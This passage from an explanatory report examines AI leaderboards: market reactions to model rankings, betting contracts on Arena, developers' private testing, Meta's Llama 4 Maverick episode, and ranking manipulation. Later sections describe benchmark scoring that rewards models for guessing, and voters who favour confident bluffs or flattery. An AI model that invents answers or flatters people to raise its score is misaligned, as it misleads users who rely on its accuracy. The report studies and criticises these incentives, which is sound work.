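The researchers recruited a representative sample of 418 people in the UK and showed each of them 15 predictions from a system that checks photographs of skin for melanoma, a type of cancer. Each participant first received one of five introductions. One group saw no examples, and three others saw example predictions in which the system was confident, unconfident or a mixture of the two. The fifth group saw the mixture and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

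The researchers then compared participants' trust with the system's accuracy on the cases they saw. Only the warning about altered photographs reliably affected how closely trust matched accuracy, and only when people rated individual predictions. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. The set of 15 cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction they received.

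A hospital buying such a system would face a different decision, and the result concerns a warning rather than a ranking. Still, it suggests that published information may matter less once people have used a system themselves, which fits the a16z executives' reliance on trials.

The study also suggests that trying out a model can fail to correct a wrong impression of it. The participants' trust did not become steadily more accurate as they worked through the 15 cases. They never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. A company would learn more by testing models on work for which it already has the right answers.

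## Do investors and bettors react to rankings?

Share and bond prices often move when a developer releases an AI model, but the available studies don't show that the model's rank causes the movement. Bettors have a more direct reason to follow rankings, because some contracts pay out according to who leads Arena's leaderboard. They traded more than $200 million of these contracts in the 15 months to October 2026.

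### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to measure how share prices respond to news. Because a share's price changes every day for many reasons, they first estimate how it would have moved without the news.

They begin with a period well before the event and work out how the share usually moves with the market. This gives two numbers. Beta (β) is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is its average daily drift. The rest of the calculation, as set out in *The Price of Permission* (2026), a finance paper, is simple:

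- Predicted return = α + β × market return
- Abnormal return = actual return − predicted return
- Cumulative abnormal return = the sum of the abnormal returns on the days around the event

Here is an invented example for a share with an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.2:

| Day | Market | Share | Predicted | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | +1.0% | +3.0% | +1.25% | +1.75% |
| Next day | −0.5% | −0.2% | −0.55% | +0.35% |
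| Third day | 0.0% | −0.4% | +0.05% | −0.45% |
| **Total** | | **+2.4%** | | **+1.65%** |

The share price rose by about 2.4%, but some of that is explained by the market's movement, so the cumulative abnormal return is 1.65%. That figure still includes the effect of any other news about the company from those three days. Averaging over many launches removes that effect only if the other news arrives at random. Launches also combine benchmark scores with prices, new products and partnerships, and averaging can't separate their effects.

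### Reactions to releases

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 65 model releases. They measured how closely each company's share price had moved with AI use on OpenRouter, then compared the fifth of companies with the strongest positive link to the bottom fifth.

When Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI released a model, the first group beat the second by 1.7% between the release and five trading days later. Adjusting for standard influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had a smaller effect. Some of the gap would probably have appeared anyway, since the first group outperformed the second by about 0.34% a week in weeks without a release from the five leading developers.

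The study groups releases by developer, not by score, so it can't show whether a model that ranked first moved prices more than one that ranked fifth. The gap also began several days before the release, when most public leaderboards would not yet have listed the model.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, came closer to testing rank, but studied bonds rather than shares. He looked at yields on US government bonds (the return an investor gets by buying at the current price) around 47 model releases. He compared models with high and low Arena scores, then models close to the best score of the time with those further behind. Neither a model's score nor its distance from the best score explained the differences in how yields moved.

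Whether people could download the model did seem to matter. Fifteen trading days after a release, 30-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below trend for closed models and 0.11 to 0.15 points above it for open-weight models.

This is some evidence against an effect of rank, but it isn't conclusive. Björkegren used Arena scores from August 2025 for models released as far back as late 2022, so investors could not have seen those exact scores when those models launched. The sample is also small, and a ranking could affect a developer's shares without affecting government bonds.

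In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied bond yields around 30 model release dates. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the falls lasted about six weeks. They were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI to arrive sooner. Björkegren, whose sample included many more open-weight models, did not find a consistent difference between those releases and others.

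Andrews and Farboodi used Arena's leaderboard only to choose which four developers to include. Their results suggest that investors care how fast AI capabilities are improving, but don't show whether investors care which model ranks first. None of the three studies tests whether investors care about reliability.

### 392 records and an infinite result

Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) studies a more relevant question, but less carefully. It covers 392 new records that models set between February 2023 and March 2026 on 46 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, knowledge and agentic tasks. For each record, it adds up the developer's abnormal stock returns from two trading days before to ten days after. OpenAI has no listed shares, so the paper uses the returns of Microsoft, one of its investors.

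| Developer | Records | Average abnormal return | t-statistic | Marked significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Microsoft's shares) | 169 | −1.3% | −3.73 | Yes |
| Google | 64 | +2.4% | 3.47 | Yes |
| Meta | 6 | +11.3% | 2.99 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 4 | −2.0% | −infinity | Yes |

The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. All four results are beyond that threshold, which is hard to square with the summary "Markets don't care" at the top of the page.

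The main problem is that the study most likely counted one movement in Microsoft's share price four times. Microsoft's t-statistic is infinite, which is possible only if every observation is identical and the standard error is therefore zero. Its four records most likely came from a single launch.

The same problem probably affects the larger samples. Each window lasts 13 trading days, so OpenAI's 169 windows add up to 2,197 days, but the whole period had only about 760. The average trading day therefore falls in almost three OpenAI windows. A model that sets ten records at launch contributes the same share-price movement ten times.

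OpenAI's figures imply that the abnormal return typically varied by about 4.7 percentage points from one window to another. If the 169 records came from 30 separate launches, the standard error would be 4.7 ÷ √30, or about 0.86 points, and the t-statistic would shrink from −3.73 to about −1.6, which would no longer be significant. Thirty is a generous guess, because Andrews and Farboodi counted 30 major release dates for four developers combined over a similar period.

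Björkegren handled overlapping windows by attributing a single day's price change jointly to several releases. Synopticon Research could have done the same, or counted each launch once.

The summary may therefore be closer to the truth than the table, but the study can't establish that either. With 30 launches, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real effect of 1%, which would be $30 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. Microsoft is also a poor substitute for OpenAI, because most of its value comes from other businesses.

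Synopticon Research also compares each developer's average share of OpenRouter's tokens in the eight weeks before a record with its share in the four weeks after:

| Developer | Records | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 91 | +49.1% | +35.7% |
| OpenAI | 110 | +17.0% | −2.4% |
| Google | 64 | +4.2% | +1.7% |
| Meta | 5 | −12.0% | −12.0% |

Anthropic's gain could reflect growth that was already under way, since a developer whose share was growing would show a gain around any date. The middles of the two periods are six weeks apart, so a share growing steadily by 5% a week would rise by a third between them even if the record had no effect. OpenAI's share fell after more than half of its records, and its average change is positive only because of a few large increases.

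### Did Gemini 3's ranking move Alphabet's shares?

News coverage often links rankings to share prices more confidently than these studies justify. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the model soon led Arena's leaderboard. A week later, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google’s revenge*, reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen 11% in five days. Shares in Nvidia, which supplies chips to many of Google's rivals, had fallen nearly 4% since the launch.

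These returns are not adjusted for expected returns, and some of the movements began before the five-day period. Alphabet rose almost 19% over the month, which implies a gain of about 7% before those five days. Oracle, which has close business ties to OpenAI, lost more than 10% in the five days and more than 30% over the month, so it had already fallen by over a fifth before the period began.

Other news came out that week. Nvidia published its quarterly results the day after the launch. The evening before Nvidia's $250 billion fall, The Information reported that Meta was in talks to spend billions of dollars on Google's AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's. That is a much more direct threat to Nvidia than a high rank for Gemini 3. Good reviews and the model's place in Google's search engine could also have helped Alphabet.

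If the launch raised Alphabet's share price, reliability was probably not the reason, given Gemini 3 Pro's 88% hallucination rate. Lichtenberg's article covers the model's record scores and enthusiastic reviews but not its hallucination rate.

### When a smaller company tops a list

A high rank should matter more to a company that sells little besides AI models. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, is listed in Hong Kong, and its share price has jumped several times alongside news of a ranking:

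| Date in 2026 | Ranking or launch | Change in Zhipu's share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | First among open models on Artificial Analysis's coding-agent test | +36.9% | Anthropic reportedly seeking funding at a valuation above $900 billion |
| 15 June | Launch of GLM-5.2 | +32.8% | US order suspending top American models overseas |
| Later in June | GLM-5.2 second on Arena's list for web development | +15.1% | JPMorgan had raised its revenue forecasts |

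The May case is the best test of a ranking, because the news was a ranking and not a new model. But GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI Stocks Surge on Anthropic Fundraising and Benchmark Results* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a competitor, rose 18.5% that day without any ranking success. The Anthropic news probably lifted both companies. If it lifted them equally, the ranking could account for the remaining 18 or so percentage points of Zhipu's rise, though Zhipu's shares may simply react more strongly to good news about AI.

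The June reports have similar problems. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026) mentions both the launch and the US order, which removed some of Zhipu's strongest competition. In *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*, Chang and Feng put the Arena rank directly below the headline, but in the text they credit the JPMorgan forecasts with improving investors' mood.

Zhipu also suffered when another company overtook it. On 16 July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third on the Intelligence Index and replaced GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the days around that launch with those of January 2025, when investors reacted to DeepSeek R1:

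| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not available | −35.1% |

Both models were close to the best of their time, so rank alone can't explain why Nvidia's shares fell so much further in 2025. Taboga argues that cost made the difference. DeepSeek reported training its model very cheaply, which made investors doubt that developers would need as many chips. Kimi K3 cost customers much more and mainly threatened other companies selling similar models. Alibaba also develops open models, but it has many other businesses and its shares barely fell.

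The timing supports this explanation. DeepSeek released R1 with its benchmark scores on 20 January, but prices moved mostly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model and its costs. Investors reacting only to the scores would have had little reason to wait.

Taboga does not adjust these returns for overall market movements and warns against reading them as effects of the launches. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July, chip shares were already falling, as Fortune (2026) also noted, and fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed.

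Investors sold Zhipu's shares before they could have known much about Kimi K3's reliability. Traders can see a model's rank immediately, but a company may need weeks to learn how often the model fails. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned within hours of the launch that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably Kimi K3 would do real work.

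### Contracts that pay out on a ranking

A ranking's effect on share prices is hard to isolate, but on a prediction market the ranking can determine the payout. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 97 cents implies a chance of about 97%.

Two of the largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, offer monthly contracts on Arena's text leaderboard. Under *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's contract terms, traders bet on whether a named model is first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given day. In Polymarket's main contract, they bet on which company has the leading model at noon. A new model could take the lead between the two checks.

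DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the sums traded each month on Polymarket and Kalshi. DeFi Rate promotes prediction-market apps, but it says the figures come directly from the two exchanges. From August 2025 to October 2026, they total about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Polymarket's monthly total peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and was $4.2 million in October 2026.

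These totals greatly overstate how much money is at risk. According to Accrue, $7.5 million of Polymarket's $29.0 million in January 2026 was on whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, would have the best model, which it did not. Traders can make tiny profits by betting against near-impossible outcomes, and those bets add a lot to the total. In a November 2025 market listed on Polymarket Explorer, a trader bought 2,000 contracts at 99.9 cents each, spending $1,998 for a possible profit of $2.

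Bettors do react to rankings. In *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, Raab (2025) describes a day trader who noticed people misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour OpenAI's GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini, waited for others to reach the same view, and made $10,000 in a few hours.

Bets are weak evidence of which model bettors consider most capable. On 24 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, but DeFi Rate reported that Polymarket's prices implied a 1.45% chance that Anthropic would finish the month first on Arena, against 97.25% for Google. These bets were on Arena's ranking, so someone could think Fable 5.2 was the best model and still sensibly bet on Google.

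The same distinction could have cost bettors money earlier in the year. By April, Claude Opus 4.7 shared first place on the Intelligence Index, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 won Kalshi's contracts every month from March to June. Some Kalshi bettors could not have bet on the winner, because the exchange lists only certain models. In July, September and October 2026, none of the listed models came first, so every contract paid nothing.

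A contract sold through the trading app Robinhood, *AI capability growth this year?*, used fixed scores to measure growth. It paid out if a model reached 1,500, 1,550 or 1,600 points on Arena before 2026. Arena's team adds 1,000 points to every rating. If they had chosen to add 1,100, every model would have scored 100 points higher, and the contract could have recorded more "capability growth" without any change in the models.

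### The setting that leaves style in

Arena publishes its text leaderboard with and without style control, which adjusts scores for the estimated influence of length and formatting on voters. Without it, a model keeps any advantage it gets from long, neatly formatted answers.

Kalshi and Polymarket both use the ranking without style control for their December 2026 contracts. Polymarket has also offered contracts based on the style-controlled ranking, but they have attracted less money. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows $2.4 million traded on the style-controlled version in December 2025, about a fifteenth of the total for the main contract.

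Neither version measures reliability, and the version with most of the money gives a confident, well-presented wrong answer the greater advantage.

### What one point is worth

A one-point lead on Arena means that about 501 of every 1,000 voters with a preference would choose the higher-rated model. Arena would usually give both models the same rank. Prediction markets have different rules for settling such cases.

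Kalshi uses rank first, then score, number of votes and release date. In December 2025, Polymarket used the score and broke ties by company name in alphabetical order. By June 2026 it used rank, then the unrounded score, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* paid nobody if two models shared the top rank, but Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* describes a contract that paid on any company that tied for the highest score.

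Imagine that Google and xAI have the two leading models, and that Arena ranks both first. The table shows who would win each contract if xAI led by a single point, and if it then lost that point:

| Contract | xAI 1501, Google 1500 | Both 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, top model | xAI | The model with more votes |
| Polymarket, December 2025 | xAI | Google |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | xAI | The higher score before rounding |
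| Robinhood, end of 2025 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Any company to reach first in 2025 | xAI | Both |

Under Polymarket's December 2025 rule, someone who bought 10,000 xAI contracts at 50 cents each would receive $10,000 in the first case and nothing in the second. Users of the two models would be very unlikely to notice the difference.

Something similar happened in mid-November 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon shared first place, although Carbon scored four points higher. Kalshi's contract would have paid only Carbon's backers if it had settled on those figures. On Polymarket the gap wouldn't have mattered, because Google makes both models.

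### Could someone rig the result?

Contracts like these give people a reason to interfere with the leaderboard. A few hundred rigged votes could change the top ranks, according to research cited in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025). There seems to be no documented case of someone doing this to win a bet, although it would be hard to detect.

Inside information is another risk. Staff at a developer may know that a strong model is about to come out, and Arena's staff may see scores before the public does. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* lists rules that bar trading by employees of the ranking's publisher and by anyone with important non-public information. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Polymarket banned bets by people who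 could influence the outcome.

The limited sums involved probably offer some protection too. Traders exchanged less than $100,000 on Kalshi's October 2026 contracts. Kalshi's terms also set a level of $25,000 per trader on each model, above which an exchange can normally ask a trader to explain or reduce a position. Polymarket offers larger sums, but a developer would probably still gain far more from first place than any bettor, because it could advertise the top-ranked model.

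## How do AI developers adapt to the rankings?

Developers have tested dozens of private versions of their models on Arena before launch, and in 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of a version that differed from the one it released. There is less evidence on whether developers also train models to suit the scoring of fixed tests. They have a reason to, because on most of those tests guessing usually scores higher than answering "I don't know."

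### Twenty-seven private versions

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. It shares the results with the developer and publishes scores only for models that the public can use. A developer can therefore enter several versions of a new model, see which one voters like best, and release that one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how common this was. They combined records of 2 million Arena battles (the site's term for head-to-head comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected battles from the live site between January and March 2025 to look for anonymous entries. They attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for models that read images. They found none from university laboratories.

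Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show voters a Cohere model less often than its rivals' models. Cohere therefore had an interest in the outcome, although the team also included researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions.

### What the best of several versions gains

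If one version really is better than the others, choosing it benefits voters too. But a version can also win through a lucky run of votes, so the winner's curse still applies when all the entrants belong to one company.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of model versions with an average Arena score of 1200. In their main text, testing 20 versions gains about 50 points, but in a summary of the same section, testing only 10 gains about 100. These figures can't come from the same assumptions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second implies about 65. The gain depends almost entirely on this spread, which the researchers chose.

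Luck alone is easier to estimate. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point is worth about seven Elo points, so luck typically moves the score by about six. If a developer tested several equally good versions, the best score would on average exceed the truth by this much:

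| Votes per version | 10 versions | 27 versions | 50 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

The researchers also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

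### Training on Arena's questions

Developers also get data from Arena, since a developer that runs its own model for the site receives every request that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% combined. Old requests help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

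To test how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
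| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters agreed with the judge, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of about 205 Elo points against that opponent, far more than luck could add. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the model had become better at producing answers Arena's users like, but not at much else. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it could miss an improvement in conversation. The experiment shows only what a developer could gain from Arena data, not that any developer trained on it.

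### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. The launch post, which the software developer and blogger Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, said the Maverick model offered excellent value for money and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Maverick was an open-weight model, but the version people could download was not the one that earned the score.

LMArena, as Arena then called itself, responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could judge for themselves. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The standard version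 ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions. Still, a company choosing a model based on the launch post would have had no clear warning that it would get a different model.

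Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's management, but his account fits what LMArena found.

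### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the findings of Singh and colleagues.

LMArena objected that the simulated 100-point gain from private testing came from an arbitrary spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, so LMArena was probably right about the size of the gain from luck. Its estimate leaves out what a developer gains by choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters, because LMArena considers that a real improvement.

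LMArena said that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were not meaningfully different. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer could still publish whichever score happened to be higher.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear and that a small developer could easily have missed the option.

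The dispute about open models was mostly over definitions. LMArena put their share at 40.9% and said the researchers had wrongly reported 8.8%. The researchers' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

LMArena correctly pointed out that the training experiment used an LLM judge and a fixed set of questions rather than human votes on the live site. It also acknowledged showing the best models more often, and said this gave visitors a better experience.

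### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | Arena still gives these only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit |
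| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models according to how many votes they need | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

LMArena adopted the last recommendation soon after the dispute. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list from 15 June 2025 and stated that all developers could test several versions.

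Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists other changes. In July 2025 Arena strengthened two filters. One filters out very common requests, which removes about 10% of votes, and the other filters out conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. Arena also began giving more weight to battles between models that it rarely pairs, to compensate for showing some models more than others. In September it started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

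That month Arena also began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the release. This goes further than LMArena's original promise, which covered only developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel. But the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether the votes from private testing then stop counting. If Arena combined 3,000 of those votes with 3,000 new ones, about half of any excess score due to luck would remain.

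Arena's rules now make a repeat of the Maverick episode harder. To get a score at launch for a model that is available on Arena before release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

### Entering more models

Developers could also gain by releasing several near-copies of a model, even without private testing. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy to an extra lottery ticket. If 10 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

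Hays and colleagues ran simulations using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 and found that a single copy could lift some models by seven or more places. Small changes in score matter because the models' scores are close together. The top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which implies a gap of about 56 points. With scores that close, 13 extra points gained by luck would move a model up about four places.

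The researchers' remedy is to make each developer rank its own models before the results are in. No model can then score higher than one that its developer ranked above it. If a developer ranks copy A above copy B, and they score 1500 and 1510, B's score drops to 1500. The developer can't benefit from B's luck because it had to choose a favourite in advance. By the researchers' measure, honest rankings would also make the scores at least as accurate as before. But a developer might rank its models dishonestly, for example to stop an unlucky score for its best closed model from lowering the score of an open one.

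In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied several other forms of manipulation. In a simulation using about 100,000 public Arena votes, adding entries for other models moved one model from 19th place to 4th. Most models gained one to seven places. The researchers did not try this on the live site and expect large leaderboards to be harder to manipulate. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. A different way of weighting wins cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raised the average possible gain.

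Neither paper shows that a developer has done any of this deliberately. Developers also have good reasons to release similar models, such as offering a cheaper or faster version.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A developer can raise a model's score on a fixed test by training it to guess when it doesn't know the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason why models still make things up. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, so students can only gain by guessing.

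Kalai and colleagues looked at 10 popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with an invented fact.

In this invented example, two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, and the second guesses on all 40 and gets 10 right. The last two columns use AA-Omniscience's net score and its 15 points in the Intelligence Index.

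| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 11 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 | 7 |

By accuracy alone, the model that made up 30 answers wins.

Scoring is only one cause of models' errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that models will make some errors after the first stage of training, when they learn from a large collection of text, even if the text contains no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model at that stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument about benchmarks concerns why later training doesn't remove these errors.

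Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' mistakes. Their argument also establishes that developers have an incentive, but not how they respond to it. A developer could train a cautious model and accept a lower score.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model correctly estimates that its answer has a probability p of being right. If the test counts only accuracy, answering scores an average of p points and declining scores none, so guessing raises the model's expected score whenever p is above zero.

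If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs one and declining earns nothing, the average gain is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above 50%.

The Intelligence Index is more complicated, because the value of a guess depends on the model's other answers. Besides the 10 points for accuracy, it gives five for a low hallucination rate. Imagine a model that answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 250 wrong and declines 250, so that its hallucination rate is 50%. If it now answers one of the questions it would have declined, its index score changes as follows:

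| Result of the guess | Change from accuracy | Change from hallucination rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.010 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

A right answer slightly raises the hallucination rate because the same 250 wrong answers are then divided by only 499 questions. A wrong guess lowers the score twice as much as a right guess raises it, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

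The general formula is:

Confidence needed = 1 ÷ (2m + 1 − h)

Here m is the share of questions the model does not get right and h is its hallucination rate. Applying this to the results given earlier produces very different thresholds:

| Model | Not correct | Hallucination rate | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 4% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 42% | 11% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 50% | 83% |
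| Claude Fable 5.2 | 21% | 57% | No level is enough |

Fable 5.2's result shows a flaw in the formula, which can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. The model declines or gets only partly right about 90 of every 1,000 questions. If it answered all 90 correctly, its accuracy would rise to 88%. But every remaining failure would then be a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, and its score would fall from 10.0 to 8.8 points. The net score would instead rise from 67 to 76.

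The index often discourages guessing on AA-Omniscience more than the net score does. But that test contributes only 15 of the index's 100 points, and most of the other tests reward success without penalising a failed attempt more than giving up.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating a confidence threshold in each question. A model would be told, for example, to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. A wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the threshold, which works out to one point at 50%, three at 75% and nine at 90%. (The paper's figure for 75% is two points, which doesn't match its formula.) AA-Omniscience's instructions don't include a confidence threshold.

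### Have models learned to decline?

Google's models now decline to answer far more often. Gemini 3 Pro's 88% hallucination rate implies that it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly around the start of 2026. By September, Gemini 4 Argon answered only about 2% wrongly, while its accuracy was 48%, compared with 54% for Gemini 3 Pro. This pattern is what one would expect if Google had trained the model to stop guessing. The test's questions may have changed somewhat between the two results, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

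The scores don't show why Google's models changed. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its index in January 2026, which would have given Google a reason to change them, but so would customers' complaints about invented answers. Other leading developers have not changed their models as much. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50% in October. There seems to be no public account of a developer training a model to decline questions because of a ranking.

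Declining at the right time also requires a model to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that recent leading models' stated confidence matches their overall accuracy better than before, but has not consistently improved at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they won't. For example, if a model succeeds at 60% of tasks and states 60% confidence on every one, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't indicate which tasks it should decline.

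### Do voters reward pleasing answers?

Voting may reward bluffing even more than an accuracy test does, because voters may not notice that an answer is wrong. Suppose voters prefer a confident answer to "I don't know" unless they spot a mistake, and they spot one mistake in five. If a model gives an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, the answer will be wrong and the voter will notice 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2). The model would lose those votes to a more honest rival that said "I don't know", and win the other 86%.

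Research on the people who rate answers during training suggests that this is a risk. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that they prefer answers that agree with them. Both papers summarise earlier studies, and neither tested Arena's voters, who ask their own questions and may judge the answers differently.

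Arena has found that factors other than answer quality affect its votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both. Its style control adjusts for length and formatting, but a short, plain answer can still be a confident bluff or flattery.

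### Gaming or improvement?

LMArena's operators argued that it is "a positive thing" if private testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences, The Decoder reported. They have a point, because developers are supposed to respond to a good test, and a model that people find clearer or more helpful is better for those people even if its developer only wanted a higher rank.

A higher score reflects real improvement only if customers get the same model and it also does better on work outside the test. Maverick's customers got a different model from the one that was ranked. Google's low hallucination rates might not carry over to ordinary use, because AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that declining is better than being wrong, which ordinary users rarely give. A model might have learned to be cautious only when given that instruction. Testers could check by asking new questions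 without it. Keeping the questions private would not rule out the problem, because a developer can train for a scoring rule without seeing them.

Better scoring rules can also make gaming less worthwhile. Arena's leaderboard for agents used to measure whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. On 30 September 2026 Arena started scoring every turn it could judge, and two weeks later it made a similar change to its measure of how models handle failed computer commands. Developers now gain more from a model that avoids mistakes than from one that makes them and then fixes them.

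## Who pays the aggregators, and can outsiders check their work?

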